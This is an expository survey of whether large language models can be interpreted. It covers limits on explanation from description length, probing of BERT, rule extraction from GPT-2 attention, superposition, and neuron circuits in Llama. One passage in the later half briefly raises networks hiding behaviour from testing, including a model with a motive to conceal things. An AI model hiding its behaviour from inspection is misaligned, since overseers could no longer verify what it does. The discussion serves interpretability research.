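These were tiny networks trained on artificial data, and success depended heavily on the training method. The data also contained indirect traces of the missing answer. Gray does not settle when large language models learn this way. The experiment refutes the claim that a transformer can only compare new cases with old ones, but it doesn't show how GPT-J chooses between "-ity" and "-ness".

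### Describing what is not a rule

Some regularities of English seem not to follow strict rules, such as the choice between "-ity" and "-ness" after "-ous", or between "give her the book" and "give the book to her". A model that predicts text well has to encode something about these regularities. The second step is therefore plausible if it means only that good models contain regularities that are not strict rules.

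It doesn't follow that nobody can state those regularities. The exemplar model is completely explicit. In the simplified form used for "pepulative", its support for "-ness" is:

support = s₁ × n₁ + s₂ × n₂ + …

Here s is the similarity between the new adjective and a stored one, and n is the number of times the stored adjective's "-ness" noun occurs. This is a weighted sum, like the one in the film-review classifier. The full model needs about 24,000 stored nouns, more than anyone would want to read, but a person can look up the few that determined a particular result and check their effect. In the calculation for "pepulative", deleting "manipulative" changes the answer from "-ness" to "-ity".

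A method can be readable without using rules, but a readable model of GPT-J's choices does not by itself explain how GPT-J makes them. The exemplar model made the same choice as GPT-J in only about 70% of the difficult cases, and two systems can agree for different reasons. The exemplar model also compares only the forms of words, whereas GPT-J can draw on their meanings and on the wording of the prompt. To find out whether GPT-J compares "pepulative" with anything like a stored "manipulative", researchers would have to examine and alter its internal calculations.

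## Whether a system too complex for short rules can be interpreted

Whether a model as large as the exemplar model of noun endings is interpretable depends on what people want to do with it. The third step of the argument, that people can't interpret what they can't state as rules, doesn't account for that purpose.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Someone who asks for an interpretable model may want to do any of these things:

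- **Run it:** work through the whole calculation in the head, or on paper in a reasonable time.
- **Label its parts:** say what each weight or neuron does, in a way that other people can check.
- **Explain an output:** find out what led to one particular result.
- **Predict its behaviour:** know in advance what it will do in the situations that matter.

Most of these distinctions come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. *Simulatability* was his term for a person's ability to work through a whole model, and *decomposability* was his term for the ability to give each part an intuitive meaning. He treated explaining an output afterwards as a separate matter. He also noted that a weighted sum with enough features can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

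A model can allow some of these things and not others. Nobody can run the news classifier *LinguaSynth* in their head, but a reader can add up the weights behind one decision. A rule can also be easy to run but hard to analyze. One such rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and then repeats the process with the result. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. A child can run this rule, but mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

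If no short list of rules captures what a model does, nobody can run the model in their head. The third step is close to true if interpreting a model means being able to do that. But most people who need an interpretation want the answer to a more specific question. A person refused a loan wants to know what in the application caused the refusal. A company testing a hiring system wants to know whether changing the name on a CV would change the score. An engineer fixing a mistranslation wants to find the part of the model that produced it.

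Having rules doesn't guarantee any of this either. Many networks use neurons that replace a negative total with 0, like the one that detected "not bad". A network built only from such neurons is a weighted sum of its inputs as long as the same neurons stay at 0. Anyone could therefore rewrite it exactly as a list of rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, use these weights". Ten neurons give up to 1,024 rules, and a hundred give up to 2¹⁰⁰, more than 10³⁰. Attention makes a transformer harder to rewrite this way, but a transformer is also a finite program. Saying that a network "cannot be stated as rules" must therefore mean that the list would be too long to use.

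### Short code, long result

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) is mainly about the length of a network's description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and students understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

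They attribute the difference to how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in Go. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would improve play, much as a list of a language's common patterns leaves out many rare ones. Ordinary knowledge is also hard to compress. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

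Lillicrap and Kording claim only that the code, the training objective and the architecture are easier to state than the trained network. They accept that nobody can communicate the data in a form that people would grasp as a whole. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens for every parameter. The training recipe explains where the network came from, but with the data included, it may be longer than the network itself.

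Lillicrap and Kording also reject a comparison between brains and gases, where temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions even though nobody can track every atom. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. They also argue that the world the brain deals with has no compact description, so a compact description couldn't do what the brain does.

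That is a good reason to doubt that a short summary could replace a large network, but most interpretations don't have to replace the network. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a forum essay, gives the example of engineers, who calculate whether a bridge will stand by treating it as rods and joints. They can ignore the crystals in the steel because small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few quantities, such as strain and heat. Networks might separate into levels in the same way, with simple operations at one level and something like a grammatical parser at another. The essay calls a complete understanding at the level of neurons "neither likely nor desirable". It presents the separation of levels as plausible but doesn't prove that networks have it.

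Lillicrap and Kording qualified their conclusion, writing that people might eventually understand a trained network, or that understanding one might be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof. Two later papers present proofs.

### Any simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) contains the simpler of the two proofs. It relies on *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces something exactly. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short description, because a short program can print "01" a million times, whereas a million random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount.

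Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. Suppose *g* has a shorter description than *f*. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the short program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, which contradicts the assumption. So *g* must differ from *f* on at least one input.

A short description may differ only slightly from the system it describes. For example, a program might multiply any two numbers correctly, except for one pair of random 50-digit numbers, for which it returns 0. "It multiplies" is shorter than any description that includes the exception, and it is wrong only about that pair. A user would probably call it an excellent explanation, but an auditor looking for a hidden trapdoor would not.

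Rao therefore also asks how large the error has to be. Let ε(k) be the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve. ε(k) never rises as k grows, but how fast it falls depends on the system. For a random function, the error stays large until the explanation is nearly as long as the function itself. For functions whose output can't change abruptly, Rao finds that the necessary length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This must describe the hardest such functions, because the sum of a thousand numbers can't change abruptly either, and it takes one line to explain.

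Rao also shows that explanations of a small region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole. A country's income tax rules may fill a book, but "each extra pound costs you 20 pence in tax" can be exactly right for one employee over a wide range of salaries.

Rao concludes from these results that no set of regulations can both allow unrestricted AI capabilities and require understandable explanations with negligible error. This would be a problem for a law that required a short account of everything a system might do. But a law that gives people a right to the reasons for a particular decision requires only a local explanation, which may be available.

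Description length is hard to use in practice because no general method can calculate it. Researchers can prove that a task has a short description by finding a short program for it, but years of failed searching don't prove that no such program exists.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao's theorem starts from a model that is already complex, so it can't show that a good language model has to be. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the task into the proof. They show that an AI system and its explanation can't meet all of these conditions at once:

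- The system works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Here, an explanation of a model is "completely faithful" if anyone can use it, together with a fixed program for reading it, to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. A model's own code and parameters meet this definition.

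"Interpretable" is harder to define, so Suzuki and Wang use a condition they consider necessary, that the explanation be short. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so someone who read for a year without sleeping would get through roughly 4 billion bits. At that speed, a small model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take four years to read, and Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1,600. Memory is even more limited, since the record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

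Let x be an input, such as a prompt, and y an output. Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, and L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Suzuki and Wang prove that:

−log Q(y | x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The constant c is the same for every model, input and output. The first term, the surprisal, measures how improbable the output is under the model. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit for an output with a probability of one half and 10 bits for one with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Ignoring the small terms, the surprisal plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the output.

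The reason is that an explanation can serve as part of a program. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. In a codebook based on the model's probabilities, where likelier answers get shorter codes, this answer gets a code of about 10 bits. Anyone with the prompt and the explanation can work out the probabilities, rebuild the codebook and use the code to look up the answer. The explanation and the code together are therefore a program for producing the answer, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The term 2 log(L + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

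The same inequality holds for averages over all the system's inputs and outputs. If the outputs are complex on average and the model predicts them with low surprise, L must be large enough to account for the difference.

### How much length the inequality forces

Suppose a system stores the phone numbers of a million people, each with ten random digits, or about 33 bits. A perfect system gives the right number a probability of 1, so its surprise is 0. If someone asks for Ann's number, the explanation must contain about 33 bits by the inequality, which is so few that the constant could cancel them out. If someone asks for the entire directory, the output contains about 33 million bits, and the explanation must be about as long.

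The minimum explanation length set by the inequality depends on the length of the output. A program can always contain an output word for word and print it, so C(y | x) never exceeds the output's own length by more than a fixed amount. For a chatbot's answer of 300 words, the minimum therefore can't be much longer than the answer itself. An account of all the information in the phone system needs 33 million bits even if each answer is short, but that follows from Rao's kind of reasoning about whole functions.

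A complex output doesn't always require a long explanation. If the output is the record of 1,000 coin tosses, its shortest program has about 1,000 bits. The best possible model can only give each toss a probability of one half, so its total surprisal is also 1,000 bits. Subtracting the surprisal from the program length leaves about zero, and the one-line explanation "each toss has a one-half chance of heads" is completely faithful. The length of an explanation therefore depends on the complexity that the model has learned to predict, and complexity that comes from chance adds nothing to that length.

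The coin example leads to a general limit. Suppose some program can calculate the true probabilities of text, and let D be the length of the shortest one. A model that used these probabilities would have the lowest average surprise possible, H. That program would be a completely faithful explanation of the model, so the inequality applies to it. Leaving out the small terms:

H + D ≥ average C(y | x)

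Any other model has an average surprise S that is at least as large as H. The inequality forces its explanation to have a length of:

average C(y | x) − S ≤ average C(y | x) − H ≤ D

The inequality therefore requires a length of at most D plus the small terms. It rules out a short, completely faithful explanation of a perfect language model only if human text has no short complete description.

Suzuki and Wang recognise that their result depends on this. They call it a "hypothesis" that no short program will generate text well, and say that numerical calculation can't confirm it. Their evidence is that text generation worked poorly before large language models. This is a weak argument by itself, because it shows only that nobody had found a short program.

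A better reason to believe the hypothesis is that a language model must contain many facts that have little to do with grammar. In 2019 Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that a person learns about 1.5 megabytes of information in acquiring a language, most of it about the meanings of words. That is 12 million bits, which someone could read in about 26 hours at Suzuki and Wang's rate. The estimate is rough, and nobody has written out those bits. But a date of birth takes about 15 bits, so the birth dates of a million people would take more space than everything in that estimate. Human text is full of such facts, and a model needs a great many of them to predict it well. Even with a perfect grammar of English, a language model would still need most of its length for everything else.

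Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use instead of seeking complete faithfulness, which is what most existing methods attempt. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research similarly thinks that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models, but considers this less of a problem than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect.

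The proof does not establish how good a partial explanation can be. Suzuki and Wang deal only with perfect faithfulness and list degrees of faithfulness as future work. The theorem does not cover an explanation of any length that matches the model 99.9% of the time.

### Long descriptions that people can use

The imaginary phone system has no short complete description, but it is easy to understand. It finds a name in a list and returns the number beside it. With the list at hand, a person can explain any answer, check any entry, and predict the effect of changing one, all without memorizing the list.

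This is a counterexample to the third step of the argument. It also weakens one of Suzuki and Wang's assumptions, that "an excessively long explanation is not interpretable, regardless of its content". A description must be short if a person is to run the whole system in their head. But a long description can be enough for checking the system's parts, explaining an output or predicting its behaviour, if it has the right form. A phone directory is easy to use because it is in alphabetical order, every number has a name next to it, and no entry affects another. A language model's parameters have no such order or labels, and the effect of each depends on others.

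Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, made a related point in a 2022 essay that compared networks with computer programs. An ordinary program can also receive more possible inputs than anyone could test, but programmers can understand it by reading its code, which is finite. A network's parameters are a finite description too, so the number of possible inputs doesn't make the network incomprehensible. Olah likened the parameters to a compiled program, which no longer contains the programmer's names for things. Specialists can often still work out what such a program does. The equivalent task for a network is to find which of its internal quantities act as variables.

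No single person reads all the code of a large operating system, yet people still repair it, so a network's size alone does not rule out interpreting it. But people designed the operating system's code in sections that they could work on separately. Nobody designed a network's weights that way, and training is not set up to divide them into sections for a reader's benefit. Only experiments can show whether researchers can find usable sections in a network.

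Another objection, from cryptography, is that someone could in principle hide behaviour in a network so well that no practical test would find it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants this, but distinguishes what a network could contain from what ordinary training puts there. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, yet software engineers do prove that particular programs meet their specifications. The reply is reasonable for networks that nobody has tampered with, but less reassuring if a model's maker, or the model itself, has a motive to hide something.

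### How much of the clarity is in the labels

Older models may look clearer than they are because people have given their parts readable names. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a small diagram of causes. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. A program can use this diagram to calculate, for example, the probability that the sprinkler was on.

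If every name in the diagram is replaced with a random string, the program does exactly the same calculations, but a reader can no longer tell what they are about. The diagram would fit someone's sleep equally well, with the season affecting the bedroom's temperature and the person's exercise, both affecting sleep, and sleep affecting the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the quantities inside a model to things in the world. A programmer doesn't show that a variable tracks trees by naming it "tree", and a researcher doesn't show that a neuron tracks trees by finding that it is often active for pictures of them.

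This argument is only partly right, as the film-review classifier's count of positive words shows. The label is true by design, but the count doesn't reliably indicate praise, because "hardly wonderful" also adds a point. A designer's label guarantees what a feature measures but not what it reveals about the review, and for a neuron neither is guaranteed.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that size also affects interpretability. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the smaller model is easier to interpret, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable and the difference hardly matters. The commenter thought it would be safer to claim that systems built on logic or probability can become unreadable too.

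Good labels wouldn't remove the problem of size. If every parameter in a billion-parameter model had an accurate one-word label, reading them all would take a person about eight years without a break. The labels would make it much easier to check a part or trace an output, but they wouldn't let anyone run the model in their head, and they might not help much in predicting how it would respond to an unfamiliar request.

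### The subject or the network

Large models may be hard to interpret because of what they have learned rather than how they are designed. The forum writer 1a3orn defends this view in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). People can write about anything that exists, used to exist or could never exist, so a system that predicts all of human writing must encode something about all of it. 1a3orn expects that any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to interpret at first, whether or not it was a neural network.

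Byrnes (2025) argues in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* that even hand-written code would become too long for anyone to follow if it tried to capture everyday facts, because the world is complicated. Programmers who wrote down that "tyres are usually black" would also have to deal with the many kinds of tyre, the ones that are not black, and the black ones that look brown because they are muddy.

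A commenter on 1a3orn's essay agreed that no easily readable alternative was likely, but objected that networks add their own confusion. For instance, they may store unrelated things in overlapping sets of neurons. 1a3orn accepted that the essay had understated the difficulties. Another commenter proposed building networks from separate modules with narrow channels between them, and 1a3orn agreed that this might make the networks easier to interpret.

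The commenters are right that the subject isn't the only cause. The arbitrary positions in word2vec's vectors come from its training method, and Gemma's separation of "New York" from one-token states comes from its tokeniser. The task for Gray's small transformers had a one-sentence rule, but finding that rule in the networks still required analysing them.

Description length offers a way to separate the two causes. The subject sets the minimum, which is the length of the shortest program that predicts text equally well, and any length beyond that comes from the network. Lillicrap and Kording mention that researchers had cut networks for a standard image-recognition task from millions of parameters to about 100,000 before further cuts became difficult, so much of the original length was unnecessary. But the compressed networks were no easier to read. The 100,000 numbers would also have to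 be arranged in a way that makes sense to people.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests a third influence, the texts on which researchers test their interpretations. The post responds to findings that many neurons have one main job. It asks whether those descriptions would also hold for nonsense, for patterns that appear only in the prompt, and for messages designed to get around a model's safeguards. As a simple test, the post proposes checking whether an interpretation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

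The post reports no experiments and doesn't discuss training data, so it covers less than its title suggests. Still, its warning applies to every label. Suppose a neuron is active for words of praise in 10,000 film reviews. A researcher who tested only reviews would call it a praise detector, even if it is also active for computer code. This matters most for people who want to predict behaviour, because the situations that worry them are often unlike any that researchers have tested.

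### Concepts that have no word

A label also works only if there is a word for what a model has learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that often there won't be. People invent words for distinctions that are useful to them, but other distinctions may help a network predict text. "Responds to legal language" might be roughly right for a neuron and still not explain why it is active for one contract and not another.

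They propose adding new words that people and models can share. To demonstrate this, they trained only the embedding of a new word and left all of a language model's existing parameters unchanged. The model wrote longer answers when the prompt contained one such word, and more varied answers when it contained another. The new words let people control the model more precisely, but both stood for ideas that people already had. Teaching people an idea so far found only in the model is harder.

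An experiment with chess suggests that a system too complex for short rules can sometimes be interpreted. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched the internal vectors of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that were rare in human games. They then showed four grandmasters positions in which these patterns determined AlphaZero's choice of move. Afterwards, all four found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to measure the effect reliably, and practice may explain part of the improvement. But the players could begin to use the patterns without naming them or stating them as rules.

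## What researchers have been able to read inside language models

The four grandmasters learned a few patterns from one chess program, but researchers have searched language models much more widely. Grammar was a natural place to start because linguists already knew what they expected to find.

### Sentence trees in BERT's vectors

In *The dog that chased the cat barked*, "cat" and "barked" are neighbours but are three grammatical links apart. "Barked" is linked to "dog", "dog" to "chased", and "chased" to "cat". The links between words in a sentence form a tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested whether distances between contextual embeddings match distances in these trees.

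They used a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict some property of a text from another model's internal vectors. Theirs consisted of a single table of weights, B, which it applied to the vector h of every word. Training on annotated sentences adjusted B until this was as nearly true as possible:

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² = number of links between word i and word j

The result should be about 3 for "cat" and "barked", and about 1 for "dog" and "barked". For each new sentence, Hewitt and Manning used these distances to build a tree, joining the closest words first, and compared it with the annotators' tree. With BERT's vectors, they recovered about 80% of the links, whereas joining each word to the next one recovers about half.

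BERT was trained without parse trees, but the probe was trained on thousands of them, so the probe may have learned some of the parsing itself. It still found about 60% of the links when given vectors from a network whose top layer had random weights. BERT's training therefore accounts for only part of the probe's score.

Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. For the control task, researchers give every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" always has tag 14 and "run" always has tag 3. The language model can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can score well only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task would deserve little trust.

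Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, BERT's predecessor, did too well on the control task. The choice of probe also affected the conclusions. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly better at tagging parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes had a much larger gap in accuracy between the real task and the control, so it was unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

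Even a good probe may find information that the model never uses. To test that, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's output changes. Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald did this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (2025).

For example, *I know what the girl saw* can end there, because "what" is already the object of "saw". *I know that the girl saw* still needs an object. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's vector space that encodes this difference. They then replaced the second sentence's value along that direction with the first's and left the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model then predicts that the second sentence will end, it must be using the information in that direction.

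Finding the direction also takes training, so the direction might work only for the sentences used to find it. Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested whether directions found with one construction, such as questions, also worked on others, such as relative clauses (*the bird that the girl saw*). They conclude that models analyse these constructions in similar, abstract ways, much as linguists do. The results also depended on how common a construction is and on the words around it. These tests are better evidence that models use grammatical structure than a probe's score is, but they cover only one family of English constructions.

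### Attention written out as rules

All these experiments looked for structure that linguists had already described. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract rules from a model without choosing them in advance. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads.

Friedman and colleagues worked with *learned features*, patterns inside a network that researchers treat as standing for one concept. To find them, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few learned features, each with its own direction. Friedman and colleagues trained one for the output of each attention head, with 2,048 features per head, and used existing autoencoders for the heads' input vectors. They then looked for the input patterns that turn on each output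 feature.

Leaving out some details, the strength of a head's output feature is:

strength = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here a is the share of attention that a token gets, and v is how strongly that token promotes the output feature. A negative v suppresses it. This sum can produce three types of rule:

| Type | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A Canadian city, then later "speaks" | Promotes "English" |
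| Absence | "Montreal", then later "speaks" | Suppresses "English" |
| Counting | The word "games", several times | Grows stronger with each repetition |

A *skip-gram rule* matches two items with any amount of text between them. (In word2vec, "skip-gram" refers to a training method instead.) Researchers found patterns like this in GPT-2. One output feature turns on at "then" if "If" came earlier, and that pair of words explains most of what it does. Another takes a longer list of words to describe, because it responds to words such as "vehicle" or "truck" followed by words such as "cruise" or "seat".

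An *absence rule* involves a distractor, a word that draws attention away from the word that matters. One output feature normally turns on at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://", but "twitter" weakens it. The measured v is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". To use invented attention shares, if "://" normally gets 80% of the attention, it contributes 0.8 × 0.119, or about 0.095. If "twitter" takes 60% and leaves only 30% for "://", the total falls to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007, or about 0.032. A distractor can therefore weaken a feature mainly by drawing attention away.

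*Counting rules* depend on how often something occurs. If every opening bracket has a v of 1, every closing bracket a v of −1, and all get equal attention, the sum is positive whenever some brackets are still open. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few examples of these rules.

### How well the rules fit

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, the researchers narrowed these to 10,000 candidates, ranked them, and kept the best. They tested the resulting rules on 100 learned features per head. Half of the test texts were those that activated the learned feature most strongly, and the rest were random texts in which it was inactive. A list of rules predicted "on" if the text matched any of them.

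Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most of the learned features well. The fit was generally worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules. For most of the features described by these rules, the researchers also found at least one distractor. This is a rough estimate, because they checked only the best pair for each feature. Only 5 to 25% of the texts that matched a rule contained the distractor, but adding it to a text weakened the feature's response.

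The test was fairly easy because random texts rarely resemble those that activate a learned feature, so a rule that is too broad can still score well. A harder test would include near misses, such as sentences that contain "If" followed by "then" but don't activate the learned feature. The test also did not account for how strongly each learned feature responded.

Even so, the result counts against the claim that none of a language model's regularities can be written as rules. An absence rule is harder to find than a skip-gram rule, but anyone can write it down and test it by adding "twitter" to a sentence.

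These rules describe individual parts of a model. A rule in the first layer can refer directly to words, but rules in later layers refer to other learned features, which need their own descriptions. GPT-2 small's attention heads have about 295,000 output features in total. At 100 rules each, a full list would have about 29 million rules, while the model has only about 124 million parameters. The list would still leave out the neurons that process each token between attention steps.

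### Why single neurons looked mixed

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed impossible to label. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons with several apparently unrelated meanings *polysemantic*.

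The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons have to encode three concepts, with directions A = [1, 0], B = [−0.5, 0.87] and C = [−0.5, −0.87]. A later part of the network can check for a concept by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing any negative result with 0:

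| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept is easy to read when it occurs alone. When two occur together, each is weaker, and when all three do, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together, and most topics rarely do. Neuron 1 changes with all three concepts, so anyone who studies only that neuron will find it mixed.

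Superposition is only one possible explanation for mixed neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could give every concept a separate direction without aligning those directions with individual neurons. With two concepts and two neurons, the directions [0.7, 0.7] and [0.7, −0.7] are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

By 2023, most of the evidence seemed to be against using individual neurons as the units for understanding a model. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In a small model its researchers studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

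Sparse autoencoders offered a way around the problem. In the example above, a sparse autoencoder would try to recover A, B and C from the two neurons' values. Its training penalises errors in rebuilding the original vector and the use of too many learned features at once. If superposition is the right explanation, the separate concepts should reappear among the learned features.

The method never rebuilds the vectors exactly, so part of the model's calculation ends up in an error term that nobody can read. A learned feature can also split into narrower ones or lose some of its cases to another feature, like the web-address feature that leaves out "twitter". Researchers usually label learned features by looking at texts that activate them, which is as subjective as labelling neurons.

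### Explaining one answer with neurons

In 2026 several groups reported that neurons were better units to study than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. For example, after *The secretaries near the cars*, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

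They looked for a *circuit*, a group of parts that together produce a behaviour. To test a group of neurons, they kept its outputs and set every other neuron to its average value. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

faithfulness = (group − none) / (whole model − none)

Suppose the whole model scores "have" 5 points above "has", and the difference is 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the kept group gives a difference of 4.8, its faithfulness is 0.96. The researchers also set only the group's neurons to their averages, which should eliminate the preference for "have".

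Circuits of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, making them as small and as faithful as circuits built from learned features. Earlier comparisons used the combined output of each layer's neurons, which mixes their individual contributions. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with learned features.

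The sentences came from four simple templates, so this is evidence about agreement in easy cases. Identifying the 200 neurons also does not explain how they work. When Arora and colleagues looked for the connections that mattered among 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

In another experiment, the researchers traced how a version of the same model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer.

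This is good evidence that the model derives "Texas" as an intermediate step toward "Austin". The group names are only approximate, though. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The summary also omits most of the 257 neurons.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group did have a consistent effect. By varying its strength from zero to double its normal value, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

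### Six neurons for "an"

An explanation of how a model produced one answer is more useful if the same parts of the model do the same job in other answers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses repeatedly (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). They ran ten million texts through the model, recorded which neurons most affected each prediction, and grouped neurons that often appeared together.

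One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". After *Diagnostic services play an*, the model's top prediction is normally "essential", but without the group it is "crucial". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the group changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average, which is large given that the word's average probability was 0.57.

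The researchers then kept these six neurons and four that are almost always active, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The preferred word's probability changed by only 0.08 on average. The six neurons therefore account for nearly all of their layers' contribution to this behaviour. The attention heads and the other 26 layers worked as usual, so the experiment does not show that six neurons can handle "an" by themselves.

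The group is also redundant. One neuron in a later layer can perform most of the group's function alone, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference because the others compensate. Someone who switched off one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Other groups choose between "is" and "are" after "there", detect a plural "-s", or copy a file name from earlier in the text. The largest class, 42% of the groups, handles common phrases such as "make up". Only 3% of the groups handle grammar, but they account for 15% of the predictions that any of these groups help explain. Written grammars of English would lead one to expect roughly this mix of a few widely used grammatical patterns and many specific phrases. The classes are only approximate, because a language model assigned them. The method finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones,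 and nobody used it on GPT-J's choice between "-ity" and "-ness".

### Can people name most neurons?

The most ambitious claim about individual neurons came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

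The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can have different jobs. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem mixed start by detecting one pattern and then come to respond to related ones. A neuron that first detected "iy" later also responded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated. Other neurons looked mixed because the tools examined only the text before the point where the neuron responded. A neuron that responds to stories about the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat".

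The essay makes a similar argument about image models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the early image model behind many of the classic examples, making ordinary improvements to its design but keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. This counts against treating superposition as unavoidable, although a result from an image model cannot settle how language models work.

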